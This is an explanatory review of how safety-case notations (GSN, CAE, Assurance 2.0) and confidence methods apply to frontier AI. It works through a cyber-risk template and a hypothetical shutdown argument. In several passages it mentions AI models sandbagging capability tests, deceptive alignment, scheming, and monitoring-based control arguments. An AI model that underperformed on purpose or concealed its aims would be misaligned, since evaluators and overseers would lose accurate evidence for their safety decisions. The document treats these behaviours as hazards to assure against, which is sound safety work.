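# Assurance-case notations and confidence methods in frontier AI safety arguments

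## Safety cases for frontier AI and the question of confidence

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system use evidence to argue, step by step, that it is safe enough for a stated use and setting. British industry has used safety cases since the 1960s, first for nuclear plants and later for railways, offshore platforms and military equipment. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

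The top claim of a safety case is the statement about safety that the rest of the case has to establish. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example in which a developer claims that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is supported by two sub-claims, that the model would give no real advantage to attackers who use known methods and that it brings no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer can test the first sub-claim. For the second, it has to rely largely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case if it finds a problem, because it cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined.

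A frontier AI safety case makes a yes-or-no claim, but some of the evidence for it is good, some is thin, and some steps in the argument depend on assumptions about the future. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers can rarely make such a claim unequivocally, so a reviewer has to decide how much confidence to place in it.

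### What a safety case contains and who reads it

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The change was part of a move away from checking compliance with fixed rules. Regulators would set goals, and operators, who knew their plants best, would choose how to meet them and argue that the plant did so. Other British industries followed after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988. The latest is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

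Most writers start from the definition of a safety case in the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes in full. The definition calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. This restriction matters for AI because a developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone may copy. A safety case for the hosted version therefore does not carry over to an open release.

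*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches each part for a hypothetical model. The scope describes a network with 1 trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use, and an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. It also limits how much the model may change before the developer must write a new case. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims. The evidence includes evaluation reports, expert consultations and findings from outside red teams, who try to make the system fail.

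A safety case must explain why the tests are enough, which a collection of test reports does not do. Showing that a developer used the best available testing techniques does not establish the top claim, because that claim is about an outcome rather than the developer's process. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system is considered unsafe until the developer makes a persuasive argument that it is safe.

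Usually the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. They need different things from a statement of confidence. The developer's engineers want to know which doubts deserve more work and when they can stop. Executives may have little technical background and need the main sources of doubt in a form they can act on. A regulator sometimes both reviews the case and makes the decision, as in nuclear licensing. External reviewers have a particular reason to probe the argument, because the developer who wrote it has a stake in the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for one of its models, bases its argument for outside review on confirmation bias and conflicted incentives.

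### Confidence and claimed probability

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, so a top claim about risk often includes a probability. Confidence is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing the claim, whatever that probability is.

Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the difference between confidence in a claim and a probability stated in the claim. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. She has been right 19 times in 20 when she predicted sun, so if her record is a guide to her future performance, she can say she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes how far her method and reasons can be trusted. If she had instead forecast a 70% chance of sun, how far to trust that 70% would still be a separate question.

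Similarly, Barrett and colleagues treat the belief that a deployed system will be safe as depending on both the probability of safety stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument for that claim. They leave open exactly how the two combine. A developer can trade one against the other. For example, it will struggle to support a claim that its model poses no cyber risk at all, but it can better support a claim that the probability of losses above some number of dollars or lives is at most some percentage.

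A reviewer's confidence in a safety argument can affect her risk estimate more than the figure the argument claims. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets an objective of a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument for this objective and thinks the true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. Her overall estimate is then at most 0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³, or about 5 in 100,000, which is some 500 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of this estimate comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so it would hardly change if the developer lowered the claimed figure to 1 in a billion.

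The weather forecaster's 95% comes from a long run of forecasts that she could check the next day, but frontier AI safety cases have no such record. There are few of them, the models change from one to the next, and nobody wants to wait to find out whether the gravest harms occur. A reviewer therefore has to get her confidence from the argument itself. If a developer only guesses that its model is harmless, its safety case gives her no grounds for confidence, even if the guess is correct.

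Goemans and colleagues deliberately kept numbers out of their top claim. They thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test results to such a threshold would suggest a rigour the field did not have. That seems the honest choice, but it leaves "unacceptable" very open to interpretation, as they concede. They assume that someone outside the safety case has already defined the term, taking the model's benefits into account. Until someone has, a reviewer cannot say how confident she is that the model's risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use broad objectives of this kind and later ones to move towards direct measurements of risk.

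### Four kinds of safety argument

How a reviewer should go about forming her confidence depends on what sort of argument she has been given. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four:

- In an inability argument, the developer maintains that the model lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards around it.
- In a control argument, the model might be capable of causing one if left unrestricted, but measures such as monitoring prevent it.
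- In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause serious harm despite the safeguards, and the developer maintains that it will not because it consistently behaves as intended.
- In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that another AI system is safe, having first established that those advisers are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Inability arguments have the most fully worked examples. Clymer and colleagues give them a standard structure with six premises: (1) a red team has worked out how users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restrained them; (2) the red team has designed proxy tasks, which stand in for the real-world capability, such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans; (3) the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at them; (4) fine-tuning reliably brings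 out whatever ability the model has; (5) the model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use; and (6) the red team is roughly as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be.

One danger in the cyber template is that the model could help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A low score on these exercises directly supports only one of the six premises, that the model fails the proxy tasks, and the other five need separate support. Clymer and colleagues consider the premise about the red team especially hard to justify, because attackers may build better software around the model than any red team will think of.

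Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as AI systems become more powerful. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but that the alternatives lacked well-established methods and would be needed when the stakes were higher. If so, developers will need more confidence in their safety cases just when they have to use the arguments they least know how to support.

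A developer can use more than one of the four. It might argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill and also that monitoring would catch any attempt to use it. Each argument meant to support the same claim on its own is called an argument leg. How much a second leg adds depends on whether the two could fail for the same reason.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assure than a reactor or an aircraft

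An engineer writing a safety case for a reactor knows what the reactor is for and can consult records of how often its pumps and valves fail. Frontier AI has no comparable agreed failure rates, and its uses are so open-ended that Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. Even the developers do not understand mechanistically how their models produce outputs, which rules out many familiar risk assessment techniques.

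Established industries also have standards, such as ISO 26262 for electrical and electronic systems in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. Such a standard can define how much rigour a given level of risk requires, and an engineer who follows it can cite compliance as indirect support for a claim about probability. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI, which leaves each developer to decide how much assurance is enough. An agreed standard may be some way off. According to AISI's account of the field, researchers disagree widely about how likely severe risks are and whether particular safety methods work.

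The evidence in frontier AI safety cases comes mostly from behavioural tests, in which the developer gives the model tasks and records what it does. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, contrast this with aerospace. Engineers do test how aircraft parts withstand bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of design decisions made throughout its development, not because no crashes occurred in testing. They object that frontier developers mostly justify a release by the absence of bad behaviour in testing. They want safety cases to begin before training and to cover choices such as how to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

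The objection is fair, but earlier records would close only part of the gap. An aircraft designer can calculate how a thicker spar will affect a wing, whereas an AI developer that changes its training methods has to test the model to learn what difference the change made. The test results may also be misleading. Buhl and colleagues warn that systems may strategically alter their behaviour to pass evaluations, for example by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a capability test. Inability arguments are particularly vulnerable to sandbagging because a low score is the result the developer hopes for.

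### How the methods reached frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024. In October, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI described how companies and regulators could use safety cases. By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put versions of the idea into their safety policies. AISI, known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024 and helped to write the cyber template. AISI's *Safety Cases* lists the template in December 2024, a sketch of a control argument in January 2025, and two more example cases by June 2025.

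Specialists in safety engineering also took up the work. Barrett and colleagues, members of a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, applied an existing method for assessing confidence to the cyber template in 2025. The taskforce then worked with City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI on the 2026 review of DeepMind's case. At the University of York, Habli and colleagues designed an overall argument that covers the model, the system around it and the ethical trade-offs of using it. They thought that work on frontier models looked at capabilities in isolation from any particular deployment. Feakins and colleagues, also at York, go further and argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the practice that made safety cases valuable.

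Four methods recur in this work. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents a safety argument as a chart in which goals branch into sub-goals until evidence can support them directly. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) serves the same purpose with a simpler set of symbols. Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, requires logically valid steps and evidence of sufficient weight. Its users then search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the case, and finally judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. In eliminative argumentation, engineers start by listing the reasons why a claim might be false, and they gain confidence in the claim as they eliminate those reasons.

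Nobody has settled how much these methods help with frontier AI. In 2024, AISI was unsure how much structure was appropriate, but expected that "most crucial details will rest on scientific debate about types and results of experiments" whatever the structure. On that view, a well-structured case can show a reviewer which experiment the top claim depends on, but the reviewer still has to judge that experiment.

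## Drawing the argument in Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence

A developer writing in prose can go from a test score to a conclusion about safety in one sentence, and a reader may not notice how much that sentence assumes. Engineers therefore often draw safety arguments as charts, in which each claim has its own box and a line connects it to whatever supports it. A reviewer can then ask what justifies a particular line. The two usual notations, GSN and CAE, differ in what an author must write down, which affects what a reviewer can check.

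### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, drawing heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how arguments are structured. The notation is well established in some industries. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains, defines six elements:

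- A goal (a rectangle) is a claim, such as "the model cannot find weaknesses in power-grid software".
- A strategy (a parallelogram) describes how the goals below it support the goal above it.
- A solution (a circle) refers to an item of evidence, such as an evaluation report.
- A context gives information that a reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy, such as a definition or the version of the model.
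- An assumption (an oval marked A) is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A justification (an oval marked J) explains why the author chose a particular goal or strategy.

Two kinds of arrow join the elements of a Goal Structuring Notation diagram. An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal to the sub-goals, strategy or evidence that support it. An arrow with a hollow head attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications. Loops are forbidden, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

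Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the point where the author attaches them. If a context near the top of the chart specifies that the model has no internet access, every claim below it holds only for a model without internet access. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

An author who puts two sub-goals under a goal asserts that, if both are true, the goal is established. A strategy is an optional explanation of this inference and does not change it. SCSC compares a strategy to a note between two lines of mathematical working, such as "divide both sides by y".

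This way of reading the arrows causes a problem when a claim rests on several argument legs. Suppose a developer supports one goal with two strategies, one arguing that the model lacks a dangerous skill and the other that monitoring would catch any misuse. Under the core rules, the goal needs both. The developer may have meant each to be sufficient alone, but the core notation cannot show this. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw in one leg therefore cannot tell from the chart whether the goal is still supported.

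### Confidence arguments and challenges

The 2021 version of GSN added two extensions that bear on confidence. One introduces assurance claim points, which are marks on the chart showing that a claim comes with an argument for having confidence in it, separate from the main safety argument. For example, the safety argument might be that a model failed a set of hacking tests and so could not help an attacker. The confidence argument would address whether the evaluators ran the tests properly and whether the tasks resembled real attacks.

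Separating the confidence argument from the main argument keeps the main chart readable, but someone who reads only that chart will miss the reasons to trust or doubt it. The mark on the chart points readers to the confidence argument, which they still have to read to judge whether it is sound.

The other is the dialectic extension, which lets a reviewer add objections to the chart. She can challenge any element or arrow, using counter-evidence or a counter-argument that has its own evidence. If the challenge succeeds, she puts a cross on its target to mark it as defeated. The developer can respond by challenging her objection.

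A reviewer should challenge the specific part of the argument that is at fault. Suppose a developer cites an accurate report that a model failed hacking tests written in English to support a claim about attackers working in any language. The report is sound, so the reviewer should challenge the arrow from the claim to the report. SCSC warns that people too easily attack valid evidence when the problem is how the author uses it, which leaves the effect on the rest of the argument unclear. When several sub-goals jointly support a goal, the reviewer cannot challenge their arrows one by one. She has to challenge the strategy that describes the joint inference, inserting one if the author has not supplied it.

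### Claims-Arguments-Evidence and its five blocks

CAE has only three elements: claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, defines a claim in its introduction, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, as a statement that somebody can assess as true or false. An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the sub-claims or evidence below it. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE, the simpler of the two notations, for their cyber template so that newcomers could follow the chart.

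An argument box could in principle hold any kind of reasoning, good or bad. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety case templates for autonomous vehicles, restrict it to five kinds of step, called blocks, which came out of a study of real safety cases:

- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts. The cyber template does this when it separates known kinds of attack from new ones.
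- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, such as a practice system in place of a real power station's software.
- **Concretion** makes part of a claim more precise. "No real help to attackers" might become "no improvement beyond the level of a junior professional".
- **Calculation** (or proof) works out a value in the claim, for example that 9 tasks out of 40 is 22.5%.
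- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to the evidence that directly shows it to be true.

A block can also include a side-claim, a warrant that states why the material below a claim justifies that claim. The side-claim for a decomposition might be that the parts cover the whole. For a substitution, it would be that the two objects are alike in the ways that matter. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side-claims out of their own templates to save space, but say that a real safety case would have to state and justify them.

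Under the strict rule for evidence incorporation, the claim immediately above a piece of evidence should be an agreed fact, and the author should argue for anything beyond that fact higher up in the case. For example, an evaluation report can directly show that a model solved 9 of 40 puzzles. Concluding from this that the model is bad at hacking requires further argument about what the puzzles measure and how hard the evaluators tried.

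Even the modest claim about 9 puzzles depends on the report being trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore divide the step into a claim about what the evidence is supposed to show and a claim that people can trust the evidence. The second claim needs evidence too, and they admit that the process could become "horribly recursive". Whoever writes the assurance case has to decide where to stop, because the notation does not determine this.

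### From the top claim to one test result

The cyber template shows how many steps lie between a claim about risk and a score on a test. Goemans and colleagues number its claims by level and mostly use decomposition and substitution to get from one level to the next. One path through it runs as follows:

1. A full safety case would claim that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. The template covers only the part about cyber risk (C1.1). A side-claim states that the developer has identified all the major kinds of risk, and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.
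2. C1.1 splits into a claim about conventional attacks (C2.1) and a claim about novel attacks (C2.2).
3. C2.1 splits into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The example (C3.1) is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The non-expert might be a data analyst, while the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience.
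4. Two sets of hacking puzzles stand in for this ability, one for finding weaknesses (C4.1) and one for exploiting them (C4.2). A side-claim (C4.x) states that the puzzles and the pass marks are adequate.
5. For each set of puzzles, the developer chooses one or more ways of running the test. The model might work alone, work with occasional help from an evaluator, or assist human volunteers.
6. The final claim (C7.1) gives the result of one such test. The evidence for it is the result itself, perhaps with an independent review. A side-claim (C7.x) states that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

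At the third step, Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This makes the work manageable, but much depends on choosing the easiest attacks correctly, and human attackers and AI models may not find the same things easy.

The argument depends heavily on its side-claims. For instance, a low score has no bearing on real attacks unless C4.x is true. Goemans and colleagues support C4.x with further claims about the choice of puzzles and the pass marks. Ideally, the developer would set the pass marks by experiment, asking non-experts and apprentices to attempt the puzzles with only an internet search to help them. But volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, so even a careful experiment could set the pass marks wrongly.

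The side-claim about the model's full ability (C7.x) also has its own branch, which divides into two claims: that the evaluators made enough effort, for example by giving the model suitable tools and extra training, and that the model was not sandbagging. A further claim is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important ways a test could understate the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues assume this without evidence.

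### The same branch in both notations

The lower part of this path is short enough to write out in both notations, using invented numbers. The developer uses 40 puzzles about finding weaknesses. Apprentices with only an internet search solve 14 of them on average, so the pass mark is 35%. The model solves 9, or 22.5%.

| Part of the argument | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding weaknesses | Claim | Goal |
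| Definitions of "non-expert" and "apprentice" | No element | Context |
| Use the puzzles in place of real systems | Argument (substitution) | Strategy, which is optional |
| A model that scores below 35% could not give this help in practice | Side-claim | Assumption, justification or another goal |
| The model cannot score 35% or more, even at its best | Claim | Goal |
| Use the result of one test in place of the model's best performance | Argument (substitution) | Strategy, which is optional |
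| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Side-claim | Assumption, justification or another goal |
| The model solved 9 of the 40 puzzles in the test | Claim | Goal |
| The report directly shows this result | Argument (evidence incorporation) | An arrow, with no element |
| The evaluation report | Evidence | Solution |

GSN has an obvious place for definitions and CAE does not. Goemans and colleagues put their definitions in a table at the end of their paper. A reader who has only their chart cannot tell whether "Technical Non-Expert" means a schoolchild or a software engineer, and the claim is much easier to support for one than for the other.

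CAE is better at showing that a step needs a reason. It gives the reason as a side-claim, which is a claim like any other, so a reviewer can ask for the evidence below it. In GSN, the author can present the same statement in several forms. If the author calls it an assumption, the rules do not allow any evidence beneath it. If the author makes it another goal, it needs support, but it then sits beside the test result as one more premise, and a reader may not realise that it explains why the test result matters. GSN does label its assumptions, though, whereas in CAE an assumption is a claim with nothing underneath.

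Neither chart shows how much confidence the branch deserves. Both would look the same if the model had solved 13 puzzles, just under the pass mark, or if the pass mark came from a guess by one expert. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are binary, so a claim with enough support counts as entirely true. They suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying these up through the chart, but leave this to future work.

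### The York case and the missing argument

Feakins and colleagues at York, who want safety cases to cover a model's whole development, offer an illustrative GSN case. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch addresses the hazard posed by the model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Another addresses deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

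Each branch then divides by time rather than by type of test. It has separate goals, each with its own evidence, for what the developer did during development, at deployment and after deployment. For CBRN weapons, a developer might start from the fact that the training data contains dangerous information and is too large to clean completely. It could then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add a further safeguard because this training is imperfect, and record who accepts the remaining risk. The cyber template has no comparable place for decisions made during training, except where they affect a test or its interpretation.

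The York case is much less detailed about evidence. It takes its solutions from published research, such as work on filtering training data and on classifiers that block attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and does not report results for a particular system. One source is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Feakins and colleagues summarise as finding that the risk of scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. A solution in GSN is only a noun phrase that names a piece of evidence, so the chart can cite this study without showing which models the researchers tested or whether the result would carry over to the model under review. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that the case covers only two of many possible hazards. The top goal would not follow until someone added the rest and gave a reason to think the list was complete.

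Feakins and colleagues also criticise how Goemans and colleagues use CAE. Their example is C2.2, the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They object that evidence supports this claim with no argument in between, and that this misses a core aspect of safety case notation.

They are right about the template. Goemans and colleagues cite the monitoring, the commitment to revise the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline quickly, but their chart shows no argument connecting any of this evidence to C2.2. The reasoning appears only in the accompanying text.

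The template also attaches evidence directly to other claims, such as the one that the developer has chosen suitable risk models, and GSN explicitly allows an arrow from a goal straight to a solution. C2.2 is a worse case because, besides the missing box, its evidence does not show what the claim says. Monitoring and an emergency plan might show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond to it, but they cannot show that there is no risk of one. Bloomfield and colleagues' rule for evidence incorporation would require the author to write out the inference from this evidence to the claim.

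Doing so would probably change the claim. The author could replace "no risk of novel attack" with "the developer will detect any novel attack and stop it before it causes unacceptable harm". That claim needs support showing that monitoring is fast enough and that the developer would be willing to withdraw a profitable product, and Goemans and colleagues list both as possible weaknesses. The claim also fails for a model with public weights, which the developer cannot recall. An extra argument box would make these gaps much easier to find, though it would not make C2.2 more likely to be true.

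### A reusable template

Inventing new steps for every safety case is slow and makes cases hard to compare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to solve this with a set of standard parts for CAE. It sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, though the categories can overlap. For example, a claim might be about a model's capability, and an argument might compare the model with an existing system. A template shows how to assemble parts into a complete case, while a pattern is a smaller, reusable piece of reasoning.

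Lee and colleagues' four patterns address problems common in AI: evaluations that uncover unexpected capabilities, the lack of a correct answer to test against, frequent changes to the model, and decisions based on a risk threshold. Where there is no correct answer, a developer can argue that a new system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This is often the most practical approach. However, they note that the older system may never have received formal certification, so the comparison can't show that the new one is acceptable unless the old one was.

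These types of argument and evidence describe the kind of support the author is offering, whereas the five CAE blocks show a reviewer what kind of side-claim to look for. If the evidence is "expert-driven", the reviewer should ask who the experts were, but she can't judge from the type alone how much weight to give their opinion.

Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. The case study shows that authors can fill in the template for a real system with a definite purpose, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI. A tender system has one task in one organisation, and its mistakes would mostly affect who wins a contract. A developer arguing that a general-purpose model could not help anyone attack a power grid has to consider a far wider range of uses. A single case study also cannot show whether reviewers reach better judgements from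 cases built with the template than from ordinary reports.

### Errors that the notation allows

A chart can follow every rule of GSN or CAE and still contain a false premise or a bad inference. SCSC says that GSN is a way to document an argument, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true. GSN's formal rules cover which elements an author may connect and how to word them. SCSC's guidance lists "leaps of faith" among the common errors, but an author can make one without breaking the formal rules.

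In the example with 40 puzzles, suppose the evaluators forgot to give the model a tool for running code, and it would have solved 20 puzzles with one. The claims that they drew out its full ability and that it cannot reach 35% would then both be false, but the chart would look the same. To discover the mistake, a reviewer would have to read the test records or rerun the test.

A bad inference can be just as hard to spot, and there seems to be one near the top of the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence that conventional and novel attacks cover every possibility, because they regard the two as opposites and so treat the claim as logically true. But their table defines conventional attacks as using techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel attacks as using speculative AI capabilities and currently unknown methods. An attack that security researchers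 have described in detail but nobody has yet carried out fits neither definition.

The developer could close this gap by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional. C2.2 would then cover more kinds of attack, including some the developer could have tested for, but its evidence would still consist of monitoring and response plans. The boxes and arrows would be the same under either definition.

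## Assurance 2.0: valid steps, stated warrants and weighed evidence

GSN and CAE give authors a way to write an argument down but set no standard for how good it has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed such a standard in *Assurance 2.0*, partly because they had seen existing safety cases work poorly for autonomous systems built on machine learning. Their method keeps CAE's claims, arguments and evidence, and limits authors to CAE's five blocks. They think stricter rules make a safety case simpler to write and review, because the author has fewer kinds of step to choose from and knows what each one requires.

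### The standard of justification

A case meets the standard if it gives an indefeasible justification for using the system. This means that the support is so strong, and the search for objections so thorough, that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A case can still be indefeasible if the developer has examined a doubt and consciously accepted it, so the standard does not require certainty. A case falls short if there may be doubts that nobody has looked for, or if the developer has not dealt with a known doubt.

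The method has three parts. In the positive case, the developer argues from evidence to the top claim. In the negative case, the developer and outside challengers search for defeaters and resolve them. The third part is an account of residual doubts. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system designed to survive any two faults. The developer may have good evidence that this is enough for every expected mission, but a third fault could still occur. Somebody then has to estimate the likelihood and consequences of a third fault, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision in the case. The evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether they would deploy the system.

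Few safety engineers seem to use the method yet. Barrett and colleagues report that at most two of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) named it as a way of gaining confidence. Barrett and colleagues still chose it for the cyber template because it was recent, fully described and one of the most developed methods available.

### Reading a safety argument as a proof

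Bloomfield and Rushby judge the positive case by natural language deductivism, which treats an argument in ordinary words as an approximation to a logical proof. The premises are the claims that rest directly on evidence. In every step above them, the lower claims must entail the higher one, so it cannot be false if they are all true. Because the premises are only what Bloomfield and Rushby call "reasonable or plausible", the conclusion is too.

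The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name as a criticism, because she thought the approach misrepresents how people argue informally. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride". They are not trying to describe informal argument in general, and they think anyone who wants a justification without gaps should want each of its steps to be free of gaps.

An argument is valid if its steps fit together logically, so each branch must conclude with exactly the claim that the step above it uses. In the invented example with 40 hacking puzzles, the step above uses the claim that the model cannot score 35% even at its best, but the test report shows only that it scored 22.5% on one occasion. Treating these as the same claim would make the argument invalid.

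A case is sound if it is valid, the reviewers accept the justification for every step, and every piece of evidence passes a set threshold of weight. Soundness is binary, so one piece of evidence below the threshold makes the whole case unsound.

In most steps, the sub-claims entail the claim only with a warrant. "If the warrant is true, the sub-claims imply the claim" is logically equivalent to "the warrant and the sub-claims together imply the claim". A warrant therefore needs evidence just as a sub-claim does, and the argument fails without that evidence.

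### Taking a model offline within seven days

Barrett and colleagues show what a warrant contributes by expanding C2.2, the claim about novel attacks that Goemans and colleagues attached directly to its evidence. They invent an argument to connect the evidence to the claim. One part limits how long the AI system could stay online after a new kind of attack, and another limits the harm the attack could do in that time. They offer the argument as an illustration, without claiming that it is strong.

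The first part claims that the developer would take at most 7 days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. It has three sub-claims:

1. Incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within 1 day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detecting the attack.
3. The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false.

These periods add up to 7 days, but the sub-claims do not entail the conclusion. Suppose that monitoring detects an attack on day 1 and the safety team finishes revising the case on day 6. The revised case shows that the risk is unacceptable, but the board does not meet to confirm this until day 13, and engineers shut the system down on day 14. If the third deadline runs from the board's decision, the developer has met all three deadlines but taken twice as long as it claimed.

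Barrett and colleagues rule this out by adding a warrant, which states that the three activities happen one after another, without delay between them. The inference then needs only two elementary rules of logic. Conjunction introduction combines the three sub-claims into one statement. Given the warrant, if that statement is true, the whole process takes no more than 7 days. Modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A then B", gives the conclusion.

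Writing the warrant down means the developer has to provide evidence that the shutdown will not be delayed, and a reviewer can ask who has the authority to act on a weekend.

Barrett and colleagues warn that an author who uses only these two rules can still make subtler mistakes, such as using one term in two senses. Their own example seems to make this kind of mistake with the words "becoming false". Read literally, the top claim becomes false as soon as the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether or not anyone has noticed. Under the third sub-claim, a shutdown would then have to follow within a day of that moment. No developer could guarantee that, and it would make the other two sub-claims unnecessary.

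More plausibly, the deadline runs from when the developer concludes that the claim is false. But the developer might revise the safety case, wrongly conclude that the model is still safe, and leave it online. All three sub-claims would be true, with no delay between the steps the developer took, yet the 7-day claim would be false. To exclude this, the author would have to add that the developer will recognise an unacceptable risk, if there is one, when revising the safety case. That is much harder to support than the claim that there will be no delay.

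Each sub-claim also needs its own evidence and warrant. For the third, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure, and the warrant is that the test was representative of real conditions. The warrant is open to doubt, because executives who would not hesitate during a drill may hesitate to switch off a product that is making money.

### Warrants that rely on a theory

Some warrants need more explanation than fits in a box. In the other part of the hypothetical argument, Barrett and colleagues claim that a novel attack using AI would not cause more than $1 billion of harm in 7 days. They support this by claiming that no past novel attack has caused losses above that amount in the 7 days after its detection. The step from past attacks to future ones requires a reason to think that AI would not make attacks much more destructive, and explaining that reason could take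 a whole book.

Assurance 2.0 puts material of this kind in a "theory", a body of knowledge that specialists develop and review outside the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a teenager who asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. To argue that Tim is a safe driver, the teenager could point out that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him less careful than usual. The father may still wonder whether these are the right four points and whether they are enough. The answer depends on accident statistics and research into how young men drive, and including all of it would overwhelm the argument. The teenager can instead cite a theory of young men's driving, and then he only has to show that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

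Several safety cases can use the same theory. The theory may include a template, with blanks for the name of the system, and preconditions that an author has to establish before using the theory. For example, a theory that relates scores on hacking puzzles to real attacks might require that the puzzles did not appear in the model's training data. If they did, the author finds out early that the theory does not apply.

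Bloomfield and Rushby expect most steps in a safety case to apply a well-accepted theory, so that a reviewer has a reliable basis for accepting them. But frontier AI has few such theories. A developer can write a warrant that cites a theory of how AI changes the speed and scale of cyberattacks, but a reviewer will probably have to assess the theory from scratch.

The historical evidence in the $1 billion example also needs care because it covers losses after detection, and an attack can do much of its damage before anyone notices it. A reviewer can see this problem without a theory, but a good theory would have to address it.

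### Weighing the evidence

Logic cannot settle whether a premise is true, because premises come from observation. Reviewers of an Assurance 2.0 case therefore weigh the evidence. If it has enough weight, they treat the claim it supports as true for the rest of the argument.

They first have to decide which claim to weigh the evidence against. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and illustrate the difference with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes that came back from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that these figures left out planes with heavy engine damage, which had not returned, so he recommended adding armour where the returning planes had fewer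 holes.

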